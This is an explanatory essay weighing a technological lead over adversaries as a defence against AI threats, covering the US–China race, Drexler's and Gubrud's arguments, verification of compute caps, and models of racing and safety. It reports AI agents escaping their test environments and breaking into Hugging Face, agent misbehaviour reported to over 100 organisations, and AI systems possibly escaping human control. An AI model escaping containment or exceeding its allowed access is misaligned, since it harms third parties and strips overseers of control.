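# Keeping a Technological Lead over Adversaries as a Defence against AI-Enabled Threats

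## What is the proposal, and whom is it meant to stop?

Keeping a technological lead is one proposed defence against the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters want a society to build powerful AI before its adversaries do, and to keep from them whatever they would need to catch up. An adversary here means a state, group or person that a society expects to use a technology to harm it. The American engineer Eric Drexler argued for something similar in 1986, before modern AI existed. Most of today's debate concerns the United States and China, but any society could make the same argument about its own adversaries.

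Who counts as an adversary depends on one's point of view. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and chain them into an attack without human help. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Chinese security analyst who compared the moment to sharpening swords while the other side mounts a Gatling gun.

### The argument in four steps

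Supporters word the case in different ways, but the core of it is short:

1. Advanced AI will give whoever holds it great power to do harm.
2. Some actors would use it that way.
3. The technology will arrive whether or not any one society abstains from building it.
4. It is therefore safer if others build it first and keep the means of building it from those actors.

Evidence of AI's growing power comes mostly from tests of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), performance in some areas doubles every eight months. A sceptic can fairly ask how much test performance translates into real-world damage. Hardly anyone disputes that some actors would do harm if they could, but people disagree about which ones.

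The proposal depends mostly on the claim that the technology will arrive anyway. A society that could prevent dangerous AI by declining to build it would not need to win a race. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls the idea of stopping untenable for two reasons. The recipe is simple enough that powerful AI emerges almost automatically from enough data and computation, and if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on because nobody has a way to make them stop. Events so far fit this claim, since the United States and China kept racing in 2026 while voicing concern about the risks, as Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) described. But they would also behave this way if each were racing only because the other was, and in that case an agreement might work.

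The conclusion is only that holding the lead is safer than letting an adversary hold it, which is far from showing that it is safe. It also depends on the leader not abusing the power itself, and it covers only misuse. Amodei lists as a separate danger that AI systems may develop goals their makers never intended, and being first does not directly reduce that danger.

### Advancing and denying

The fourth step combines two policies that people often discuss as one. If a society reaches some capability in month *a* and its adversary reaches it in month *b*, the society's lead is *b* − *a*. The society can lengthen this lead by advancing faster, which makes *a* earlier, or by denial, which makes *b* later. Denial means any measure that keeps an actor from obtaining a technology or what is needed to make it.

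Advance and denial can each be pursued without the other. The American company Meta pursued advance alone when it spent years improving its Llama models and published them for anyone to download, including Chinese laboratories. The Netherlands practises denial without advance. It has no frontier model, but China cannot buy the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes to print the finest chips. Kyle Chan's testimony to a committee of the US Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), asked for more electricity, more openly published American models and more computing power for universities, which would speed up the United States without denying China anything.

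An earlier *a* may also bring an earlier *b*, because rivals can learn from a new model once the leader sells access to it. Denial has a similar drawback. Chan thinks American controls on chip sales slowed China in the short run but pushed it to build a chip industry that may help it later.

### The adversaries

In most of this literature, the adversary is a rival great power. Such a state has the money and engineers to train its own frontier models, and the armed forces and spies to use them. Anthropic gives the example of a Chinese laboratory building a model like Mythos Preview before any American laboratory does. Chinese state hackers would then have a tool the defenders lacked, and could use it to push further into critical American infrastructure.

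A smaller hostile state usually cannot train such a model, but it may not need to. In the Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), Greg Allen and Taniel Chan pointed out that long-distance drone delivery technology could give weak states a form of long-range precision strike, an ability strong states have long treated as their own. The study also listed preserving American technological leadership as one of three policy goals, along with peaceful use and preventing catastrophe.

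Terrorists and criminals have even fewer resources, and use what others publish, sell or fail to guard. Amodei stresses the threat that AI could help terrorists with biological weapons. Criminals have apparently already used AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, to break into South Korean banks and other financial firms. The attacks, in the autumn of 2026, hit 16 firms and exposed 100,000 records, as Park (2026) reported in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*. South Korea's president said that AI now lets people hack easily without special skills, as Smalley (2026) reported in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. Poor defences also helped. Regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they reviewed.

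The security company CrowdStrike identified the attacker as a financially motivated actor who possibly spoke Chinese. According to Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, the attacker ran a Chinese tool for automated break-ins with two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3. The attacker also used Grok 4.6, an American model, and ran the sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Kyle Chan had warned in April that misuse would draw on both countries' models. Keeping a lead over China and defending against criminals are therefore different goals, and a policy can achieve one without achieving the other. "Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats keeping AI from terrorists as a separate task, which it calls nonproliferation and defines as preventing more actors from acquiring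 a dangerous capability.

### What an AI system consists of

What a society could withhold depends on what goes into a model. Developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers. They feed it text with the next word hidden, have it predict that word, measure the error, and adjust every number slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of words, then train the model further on worked examples and scored tasks. The resulting numbers are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

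All this takes specialised chips, tens of thousands of them for a large model, because it involves enormous numbers of multiplications that must run in parallel. The processing power these chips supply is called compute, and a developer needs it again each time someone uses the finished model. The data are text, computer code, images and, increasingly, output from other models. The algorithms are the design of the network and the methods of training it. Skilled people choose among all these, and much of what they know is not written down.

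How far one ingredient can substitute for another is disputed, and much of the case for denial depends on the answer. Anthropic holds that talent, data and algorithms are useless without enough compute, and that better algorithms multiply the effect of compute but don't replace it. Chan gives more weight to clever algorithms. Chinese laboratories, short of chips, have built models that use only a fraction of their weights for each word and store those weights less precisely to save memory. American developers use both methods too, but the Chinese firms rely on them more, and they have stayed within months of the frontier.

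Some of the ingredients are also much harder to guard than others. A chip factory costs billions and is too big to smuggle across a border, while a model with a trillion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

Most people who use AI never hold the model's weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests over the internet, and the model runs on the company's machines and sends back only the answer. The company can refuse a request, log it or close the account. Developers of open-weight models give up all of that control by publishing the weights for anyone to download and alter. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House of Representatives' China committee, put the cost of removing the safeguards from one leading Chinese open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of compute.

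Distillation is a route between the two. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which passes on some of the stronger model's abilities without transferring its weights. Several American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this through networks of fake accounts. Chan accepts that it happens on a large scale but, citing the original research those laboratories publish, doubts that it explains most of China's progress.

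### How to measure a lead

The commonest unit is months: how long ago did the leader have a model as good as the follower's best one today? The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, answers with a method from school testing. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each test question *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of a right answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)),

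so that a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. It then fits the abilities to the results of many models on many tests, and looks for the date at which American models passed the level in question.

On that basis, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model of the spring, about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. The estimates differ because they rely on different tests. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, the Chinese model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%, but on CAISI's private test of translating programs into other programming languages, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust because it fixed its list of tests beforehand and some were not public, so no developer could have prepared for those. Its estimate is also close to the long-run average.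 Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

An average of this kind hides differences between fields. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, in the summer, the model matched an American model from December 2025 overall, but one from February 2026 in cyberattack skills. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, overtook the best public American models at building the visible part of websites, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) declared the American lead all but gone. Five days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed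 28.5. Kimi K3 also failed in all 41 cases where it was asked to turn known browser flaws into full control of the target, while the American models succeeded in 20 on average. The cyber assessment is the one to use for a question about security.

The American lead looks much larger when measured in compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Compute is a better measure of what a country could build next than of what it has now.

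The American lead may not exist if measured by use. Chan told Congress that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on a Chinese model. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are used across the American economy, often without anyone keeping track of them. American companies earn far more revenue, however, because they charge for access to their models. Lauryn Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to the cheaper alternative.

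For some threats, the gap is the wrong thing to measure. CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, recommends judging Chinese systems by what they can do, whatever their distance from the frontier. The House committee's own evidence supports this, perhaps unintentionally. The committee warned that Chinese models no longer trail by a safe six months in cyber capabilities, and cited a Zhipu model that had matched Mythos Preview after five. Five months is not very different from six, but anyone could now download an ability that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release.

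### Who makes the case, and who resists it

Among AI companies, Anthropic makes the fullest case for the proposal, and wants democracies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It also sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal. The US House Select Committee on China complained in April 2026 that the United States and its allies have not made full use of their control over the chokepoints of chipmaking.

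People disagree with the proposal for different reasons. Chan would keep both halves of it but put most of the effort into American progress rather than export controls. Some critics object to the choice of adversary. They argue that a government can be autocratic at home without threatening other countries, and that rivals should be judged by whether they are aggressive. Chinese officials and state media call the controls futile, though Anthropic suspects they say so for effect. Others reject the premise that the technology will arrive anyway, and would prefer that nobody build it or that everybody share it.

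## Why not simply stop the technology, or share it?

Eric Drexler made an early case for a technological lead in chapters 11 and 12 of *Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986). He went through the ways a society might avoid a race for dangerous technology, found fault with each, and settled on a lead because nothing else seemed to work.

Most of the book is about assemblers, which still do not exist. Drexler expected engineers to build these molecular-sized machines, which would put products together atom by atom and could also copy themselves. AI matters to the argument because automated engineering would speed up the design of everything assemblers could make. A state with both technologies could quickly build a decisive arsenal. It could also manage without its own people, since machines would do the work and the policing.

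Drexler uses the term "leading force" for whoever is furthest ahead in these technologies, whether one state or several acting together. Some leading force will exist whatever any one society decides. A society that drops out leaves the position to somebody else, so Drexler keeps asking who would hold it next.

### Ways of stopping the research

Researchers could personally refuse to do work that leads to dangerous machines. Drexler remarks that most people already abstain, because they are not researchers, and that the work goes on because others take it up.

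Local suppression means lobbying for laws against the research in one city, country or alliance. Such campaigns have a good record against local dangers, such as pollution from a factory. But a popular movement can stop research only where the public has power over the government, so complete success would hand the lead to a more repressive state. Drexler thought this worse than unilateral nuclear disarmament. Nuclear weapons can destroy a country but cannot occupy or govern it, so a disarmed people would have some hope of resisting. A state with assemblers and advanced AI could rule a conquered population directly, or kill it.

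Drexler found a worldwide ban by agreement more promising, provided inspectors could verify it, but he concluded that they could not. He took some encouragement from nuclear weapons, which need particular isotopes of rare metals, so a treaty can define what it forbids, and inspectors can find reactors and missiles because they are large. But he saw no clear line between biochemistry and nanotechnology, or between ordinary computing and AI, so a ban would have no natural point at which to stop research. Each small advance would also bring medical, military or commercial benefits that some government would want. Inspection would fail because assemblers are microscopic and software has no physical size. Inspectors could never rule out that a breakthrough might be close in some laboratory, or eventually in a hacker's basement.

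If inspectors cannot find the research, threats of force cannot stop it either. One power would have to conquer and occupy its nuclear-armed rivals, then suppress its own research and watch the whole world for ever. If it missed something, nobody would have been free to work openly on defences. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a related but much less demanding present-day option, a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance. This requires no occupation, but states must notice the bid in time.

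Despite these failures, Drexler thought activists could usefully press for selective delay, which postpones a particular danger until defences against it are ready.

### Racing, balancing and sharing

The opposite course is an all-out effort by one side. Drexler did not believe democracies could keep such a project secret, because too many people would work on it for too many years. Soviet leaders would learn of it, suspect it was meant to produce a decisive weapon, and perhaps attack while they still could.

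A balance of power looked like a middle way, but Drexler thought that with fast-copying assemblers or advanced AI, a lag of one day could be fatal. A rough balance had kept a kind of peace for four decades, when a country could lag by several years in technology and still defend itself.

Writing during the Cold War, Drexler took seriously the idea that the two blocs could develop the technology together, which could in principle guarantee a balance. American and Soviet crews had docked their spacecraft in orbit in 1975, and engineers on both sides shared the language of mathematics and diagrams. Joint work might be easier to negotiate than arms control, since it creates projects instead of cancelling them. To verify a ban on AI, each side would have to keep experts in the other's laboratories all the time, which is already close to cooperation.

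Drexler rejects joint development because equal strength does not make either side safe. Two gunmen with drawn weapons are evenly matched, but whoever shoots first survives. Joint development could leave both blocs with terrible weapons and no protection, and it would not address the dangers from other states, hobbyists or accidents.

### Keeping the lead without threatening anyone

Drexler's own proposal therefore centred on protection by active shields, automated defences that would seek out and destroy dangerous devices much as white blood cells deal with germs. He argued that the democracies, which he considered the leading force in 1986, should stay ahead and use the time to build these shields.

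At home, this requires a lead large enough to allow caution, and institutions that people can trust with the breakthrough. Drexler wanted the democracies to keep their lead over hostile powers while appearing as little of a threat to them as possible. He thought the democracies' institutions should be as open as their task allows and slow to change their aims, so that even opponents could have some confidence in them. He also thought the democracies should offer the Soviet Union a part in the work and never threaten any government's control of its own territory. In his view, a strong but unthreatening leader could probably manage without Soviet cooperation, because its opponents would gain nothing by attacking.

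The proposal's weakest point is that a shield that stops all of an opponent's weapons also disarms the opponent, whatever its builders intend. Drexler wanted shields that could only defend, but in 1986 a Soviet general would have had to take that on trust. Drexler admitted that a non-threatening posture is doubly hard for a side that insists on staying stronger.

### The tactics for buying time

Drexler proposed several ways to use assemblers without giving them away. One was a limited assembler, which would make approved goods but could not copy itself. *Unbounding the Future*, his 1991 sequel with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, gives personal computers and running shoes as examples. In the same book, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle says that self-copying is the ability to regulate, since devices without it need only the ordinary laws on safety and use.

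Researchers would do their experiments in sealed laboratories, where they could build anything, even something deliberately dangerous, but could get only information out. The small scale makes this more plausible. A whole laboratory would fit in a few cubic microns. For a device one micron across, a wall one centimetre thick is like a wall many kilometres thick for a person, and a spark of static electricity would be enough to burn the contents. The leading force would also hide the records of how its engineers made the first assemblers, so that rivals could not use the same method.

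Drexler regarded all this as a delaying tactic, because it restrains only people who depend on the leader's devices and records. A rival who independently works out how to build an assembler has an unlimited one. The 1991 book assumes that someone will eventually escape the rules and make new weapons, and it says the main purpose of regulation is to buy time for defences. The book's answer to whether states can keep the peace in the meantime is "an apprehensive maybe", in the Foresight Institute's text.

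The nearest thing to a limited assembler today is an AI model whose developer keeps the weights and sells only the answers. But others can train their own models on those answers, a technique called distillation, whereas nobody could learn to build an assembler by studying its products.

### What depended on assemblers and on the Soviet Union

Drexler's objection to a balance of power comes mostly from the arithmetic of copying. Mark Gubrud, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), supposed that an assembler might copy itself in 15 minutes. If two sides build up in this way and one starts *t* minutes late, it is outnumbered by a factor of

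2^(*t*/15),

which comes to 4 after half an hour and 16 after an hour. The gap closes only when the leader runs short of materials or energy. On those assumptions, Drexler's fatal day is if anything generous.

Nothing in AI yet multiplies as quickly as Drexler's assemblers would. A model's weights take minutes to copy, but every copy needs chips to run on, and a chip factory takes years to build. Chinese models have trailed American ones by months since 2023, and that lead has not enabled the United States to disarm China. A rough balance between AI powers is therefore more plausible today than Drexler's argument allows. His argument would regain its force under rapid recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a more capable successor, because a small lead might then grow as quickly as a population of assemblers.

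The most frightening argument against local suppression doesn't apply without assemblers, since no present AI can occupy a country, but the other arguments still hold. A society that stopped building AI would still face other people's AI hackers, and might have worse defences against them. Personal restraint is no more effective than before, and conquering a nuclear power is no safer.

The danger arises among rivals of any kind and is not limited to dictatorships such as the Soviet Union. In one scenario in the 1991 book, Soviet decline loosens the ties between democracies. In another, Japan leads a race for molecular manufacturing, Europe resents it and the United States hurries to catch up. Strategists on all sides play through the possible wars and, in the Foresight Institute's version, "come away shaken". But these scenarios also undermine the proposal, because Drexler's leading force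 was an alliance, and a common enemy did much to hold it together.

### Would rivals let the lead stand?

In 1986 Drexler saw no reason why the democracies could not keep their lead, but Gubrud saw several. American military planners of the 1990s hoped to remain superior indefinitely, and many took the quick victory over Iraq in 1991 as a preview of future wars. Gubrud pointed out that Iraq had no allies and its weapons were a generation old, so its defeat was no guide to a war between equals. Gubrud argued that planners who count on a permanent advantage assume the enemy will act as expected and will not match their technology.

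Gubrud's stronger argument is that getting a technology early costs steeply more with each year of advantage, so countries that cannot afford a crash programme may still get it soon after the winner. The winner then has a few years at most in which to impose a world order where no competitor may rise. Otherwise it will face an equally armed rival. Gubrud doubted that politicians in a democracy would impose such an order, since doing so could mean attacking a large nuclear power that had not provoked them. But rivals would not count on that restraint, and their fear of being at the winner's mercy would be enough to start an arms race, even if nobody ever gained so large an advantage. Gubrud concluded that "peace through strength", pursued by one country alone, leads towards the next world war.

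China's progress in AI on far less compute supports the point about cost. But Chinese models have stayed behind, so a modest lead can evidently last for some years. Gubrud's criticism also applies more to a country that wants to dominate than to one that wants time to prepare defences, which was Drexler's aim. The criticism's weakness is the alternative Gubrud called for, an integrated international security system with arms control and highly intrusive inspection. Gubrud conceded that this would take unprecedented cooperation and might collapse if states kept threatening each other.

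Drexler has since moved much of the way towards Gubrud's position. Drexler's *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025) argues that any bid for global dominance is a gamble, because nobody can judge present or future AI capabilities well enough. Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) adds that under such uncertainty, seeking peace through strength becomes indistinguishable in practice from seeking the ability to attack. Drexler now wants great powers to aim for defences that each side can verify, and to press reluctant rivals to do the same by warning of the dangers of the race.

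Drexler illustrates the choice with a table of payoffs. If both sides cooperate, each gets 95. If one seeks dominance while the other cooperates, the first gets 100 and the second −100. If both seek dominance, each may end up anywhere between those extremes. Drexler thinks that well-informed states with enough confidence in each other would cooperate, but this depends on that confidence. If an even race counts as 0, each side does better by seeking dominance, whatever the other does. It gets 100 instead of 95 if its rival cooperates, and 0 instead of −100 if its rival also seeks dominance.

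Detection changes the sum. Suppose that each side notices the other's bid for dominance in time with probability *q*, and that both then fall back into the even race. A state that believes its rival will cooperate with probability *r* can expect

95*r* − 100(1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)

from cooperating, and 100*r*(1 − *q*) from seeking dominance. Cooperation is the better choice when

*r* > (1 − *q*) / 0.95.

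Under Drexler's illustrative payoffs, a state never gains by cooperating if neither side can detect cheating. If each side catches half of the other's attempts to cheat, a state gains by cooperating only when it thinks its rival is at least 53% likely to cooperate. If each catches 90%, the threshold falls to 11%. With any similar payoffs, good inspection can make up for most of the trust that rivals lack.

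Drexler expects advanced AI to supply both the inspection and the defences, and presents as a truism that AI resources in the right places "can thwart anything". This is a hope about future systems, and a government that wants to halt AI before they exist has to rely on cruder methods.

### Could anyone verify a halt?

Frontier AI models now need so many chips that the buildings housing them draw as much power as a town, whereas in 1986 Drexler could reasonably imagine a decisive AI program on a computer in a basement. Epoch AI tracks the largest sites using satellite photographs and planning documents. AI development therefore has some of the physical bulk that made nuclear weapons easier to control.

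*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for a halt to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but would leave developers free to build AI with one or two of these qualities. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. He proposes to enforce the halt mainly by capping compute, at about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. Security features would make chips report their location and stop working without a valid licence. Aguirre believes that the United States and China could each want an agreement on these limits out of self-interest, because neither could be sure of controlling what it built.

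Governments can agree on a numerical cap even if, as Drexler complains, AI has no natural stopping point. The cap is also high enough to police, because training runs that reach it need so many chips and so much electricity. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. A run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy about 80,000 of these chips for a year. With cooling, they would draw around 110 megawatts, as much as about 90,000 American homes.

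An inspector who finds a data centre still can't tell what its chips are doing, because training a forbidden model looks much like serving customers from outside. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on, and that the developer keep a record of the training data and settings. Inspectors could then repeat a short stretch of the training and check that it led from one snapshot to the next. They would also need a register of who owns the world's AI chips, since a secret site would save no snapshots for them. The scheme is demanding, but less so than the permanent exchange of experts that Drexler thought necessary.

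Verification is therefore much more feasible than Drexler supposed, at least for large training runs, though it is much less feasible for models that already exist. Open-weight models are on countless private machines, and governments cannot recall them by treaty. Developers can also improve a finished model with further training or better software around it, using far less compute than it took to make.

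Better algorithms are a slower but more serious problem. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for language models to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 80,000 chips a year to train today would take about 3,000 chips the same time three years later. Those chips would draw about four megawatts, little enough to hide in an ordinary industrial building. Governments could lower the cap every year to keep up, but each reduction would forbid more harmless work and make cheating easier to conceal.

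A halt also needs governments that want one, and the commercial and military benefits that Drexler expected would defeat a ban are larger now than in 1986. Some opponents of the race therefore ask only for delay. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's researchers do not believe that people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but think they can slow it down until the world is ready. The proposal is close to Drexler's selective delay, except that Drexler wanted the leading force to keep advancing.

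A cap on compute may not hold for fourteen years, because better algorithms need less compute. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year until 2040, a training run that now takes 80,000 chips a year would take one chip about six days. The real reduction would be far smaller, because developers find many improvements through experiments on large clusters, and a halt would stop those experiments. But a long halt would have to restrain research on algorithms as well as the use of chips, and that research can continue in the kind of small laboratory that Drexler thought no inspector could watch.

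## How would a lead make a society safer?

Supporters expect a lead to make a society safer in four ways, though building a dangerous technology first protects nobody by itself. Defenders could use a new capability before attackers have it. The leader's armed forces would be stronger than its adversary's. Its developers would have time to work carefully, and its diplomats would have more to bargain with. Each of these benefits requires something different of the lead, and working more carefully uses up some of it.

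### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic relied on all four in its May 2026 paper, the fullest current statement of the case. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls, stopped Chinese laboratories from distilling American models, and adopted AI quickly across its economy. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American company makes an advance as large as Mythos Preview, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030.

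In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open. Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China makes up the difference by deploying them sooner in its factories, offices and armed forces. Chinese military hackers gain access to infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres in poorer countries, which gives Beijing influence there.

The second scenario looks much like 2026, when American government testers put a leading Chinese model about eight months behind. Anthropic thinks democracies in that scenario would have no security advantage from AI, despite having developed it first. By that reasoning, a lead of roughly the present size does little for security, and the case depends on getting a longer one. The paper gives no calculation showing that 12 to 24 months would be enough.

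Anthropic also gives a reason for a lead that has less to do with the leader's own safety. Dictatorships have always needed people to watch and punish other people, and AI could do that work instead. A lead over China does little to prevent this, because the surveillance in Xinjiang that Anthropic describes relied on facial recognition and biometric data, which don't require a frontier model.

Anthropic would profit from the first scenario, in which Chinese firms sell AI to almost no one except a few autocracies. Two of its three requests to policymakers are to promote exports of American AI and to stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and claims a potential market of $30 trillion. Nvidia, which argues against tighter controls,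 also has a commercial interest because it sells chips. Anthropic's interest does not make its argument wrong, but it is a reason to check each mechanism separately.

### Defenders use the capability first

A model that finds software flaws is as useful for fixing them as for exploiting them, so it matters who has it first. Anthropic says the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

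The lead has to last as long as the repairs. Suppose that defenders need 12 months to repair their systems, and that attackers get the same capability 8 months after the defenders do. The defenders are then exposed for 4 months. If they take 3 months to get started, they are exposed for 7. In general, with repairs that take *R* months, a delay of *D* months and a lead of *L* months, the exposure lasts

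*R* + *D* − *L*

months, or no time at all if the result is negative. A 12-month lead, the bottom of Anthropic's target, is just enough for defenders who start on the first day.

A lead too short for defenders to repair every system still helps, because each repair leaves one fewer system to attack. Suppose there are 1,200 vulnerable systems and engineers repair 100 a month. With no lead, the total exposure is 7,200 system-months (one system-month is one system exposed for one month). With an 8-month lead, only 400 systems are still vulnerable when the attackers arrive, and the total is 800. If repairs start 3 months into that lead, the total rises to 2,450, about three times as much. These totals somewhat understate the risk, since an attacker can pick any system that is still vulnerable and may need only one. But sensible defenders would reduce that risk by repairing the most important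 systems first.

American defenders were not well placed to start on the first day. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that the government's main agency for protecting infrastructure from hackers had lost about a third of its staff, or about 1,000 people, and planned to hire back just over 300.

The lead that matters here is the time between defenders' first use of a capability and attackers' first use of it. The gap between two countries' best models may be a poor measure of that time. Defenders can't benefit from a model that stays inside a laboratory, so some companies run early-access programmes. Attackers can use any model that anyone publishes. A Chinese company matched Mythos Preview after five months with a model that anybody could download, and on the figures above, a five-month lead leaves seven months of exposure.

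This mechanism also works only against dangers that have a remedy. Engineers can repair most software within months, but a defence against a new virus may take years. The leader's government also has to want the repairs. Its own spies may prefer to keep some flaws open to use against the adversary, which brings the first mechanism into conflict with the second.

### The military balance

Anthropic expects a state that controls a new model to put it to military use within weeks, for example to choose targets, coordinate swarms of drones or find flaws in an enemy's software. The Chinese army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles. Better AI should also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in one technology should become a lead in the others. Anthropic thinks an overwhelming advantage would deter aggression.

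A country must take several steps to turn a better model into a stronger army. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that a higher test score does not itself produce drones. Someone has to design them, find the minerals, build the factories and train the units. A country that leads in models may also trail in robotics, or lead in cyberattack but trail in cyberdefence. Bauschard would therefore ask whether a claimed lead works outside tests, can overcome the other side's countermeasures, and will survive the next model release.

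Anthropic's estimate of weeks is plausible for hacking, where the weapon is software, but the pace for drones and missiles depends mostly on factories. Anthropic partly concedes this in its second scenario, where China shifts the balance of power with slightly worse models because it deploys them faster.

A lead in compute may be a better guide than a lead in models to how much AI the leading country could deploy. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American compute advantage over China at about nine to one. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States spent the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for running AI (8.5 units to China's 0.5). Parrack imagines several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. This argument is persuasive for cyber conflict but much less so for naval conflict.

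The advantage also disappears if the AI does not obey. Bauschard points out that Amodei warns of AI systems escaping human control, yet assumes when he discusses China that they will keep obeying states. A leading state that wants to rely on AI in its armed forces first has to make it reliable, and an impatient state might not take the time. Unlike repairing software, gaining a military lead also makes the adversary less safe, and could tempt it to attack while it still can.

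### Room for caution

Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the same idea.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

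Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It has no reason to overtake as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if that is lower. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety of 0.3 and leaves a 70% risk of disaster. A lead of 0.6 reduces the risk to 40%. Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.3 reduces the risk to 40%, and a lead of 0.6 eliminates it.

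On this scale, a lead of 1 equals all the ground a team would lose by taking every precaution. If complete precautions took 24 months, an 8-month lead would count as one third, and between bitter enemies it would leave a 67% risk. Anthropic's 12 to 24 months would leave a risk between 50% and zero. But if complete precautions took ten years, even a 24-month lead would leave an 80% risk. These figures illustrate how the value of a lead depends on how long precautions take, and they should not be read as forecasts.

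Less intuitively, information can increase the risk of disaster in the model. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the risk is zero if neither knows even its own capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Published comparisons of American and Chinese models might therefore make the race more dangerous, though Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust.

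### Why a leader may not use the room

The second team may come from the same country as the leader. Export controls widen the gap between American and Chinese companies but not the one between Anthropic and OpenAI, and Karpf describes the industry as an outright race for customers and investors' money. In the model, extra teams raise the risk because the runner-up is usually closer to the leader. With capabilities between 0 and 1, an enmity of 1 and full information, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

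The model also assumes that a leader knows how safe its AI is and cares enough about avoiding a disaster. A company may misjudge its AI's safety, and it may care too little about a disaster because much of the damage would fall on other people.

The United States was ahead of China throughout the summer of 2026, so that summer was a fair test of whether a lead makes developers careful. The lead evidently did not make OpenAI careful enough. Its agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face. According to Parrack, OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. OpenAI became more cautious only after the damage, when it cancelled a release over safety concerns.

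Frazier and Rozenshtein would use the Defense Production Act, a law on industry's part in national defence, to deal with domestic competition directly. The Act lets the US president set up voluntary agreements between companies and gives those companies a defence against antitrust suits. AI companies could then agree not to release models with certain capabilities. Frazier and Rozenshtein also want more public research into how AI works. Private investors put about $23,000 into AI for every dollar that goes to the national programme that lends researchers computing power.

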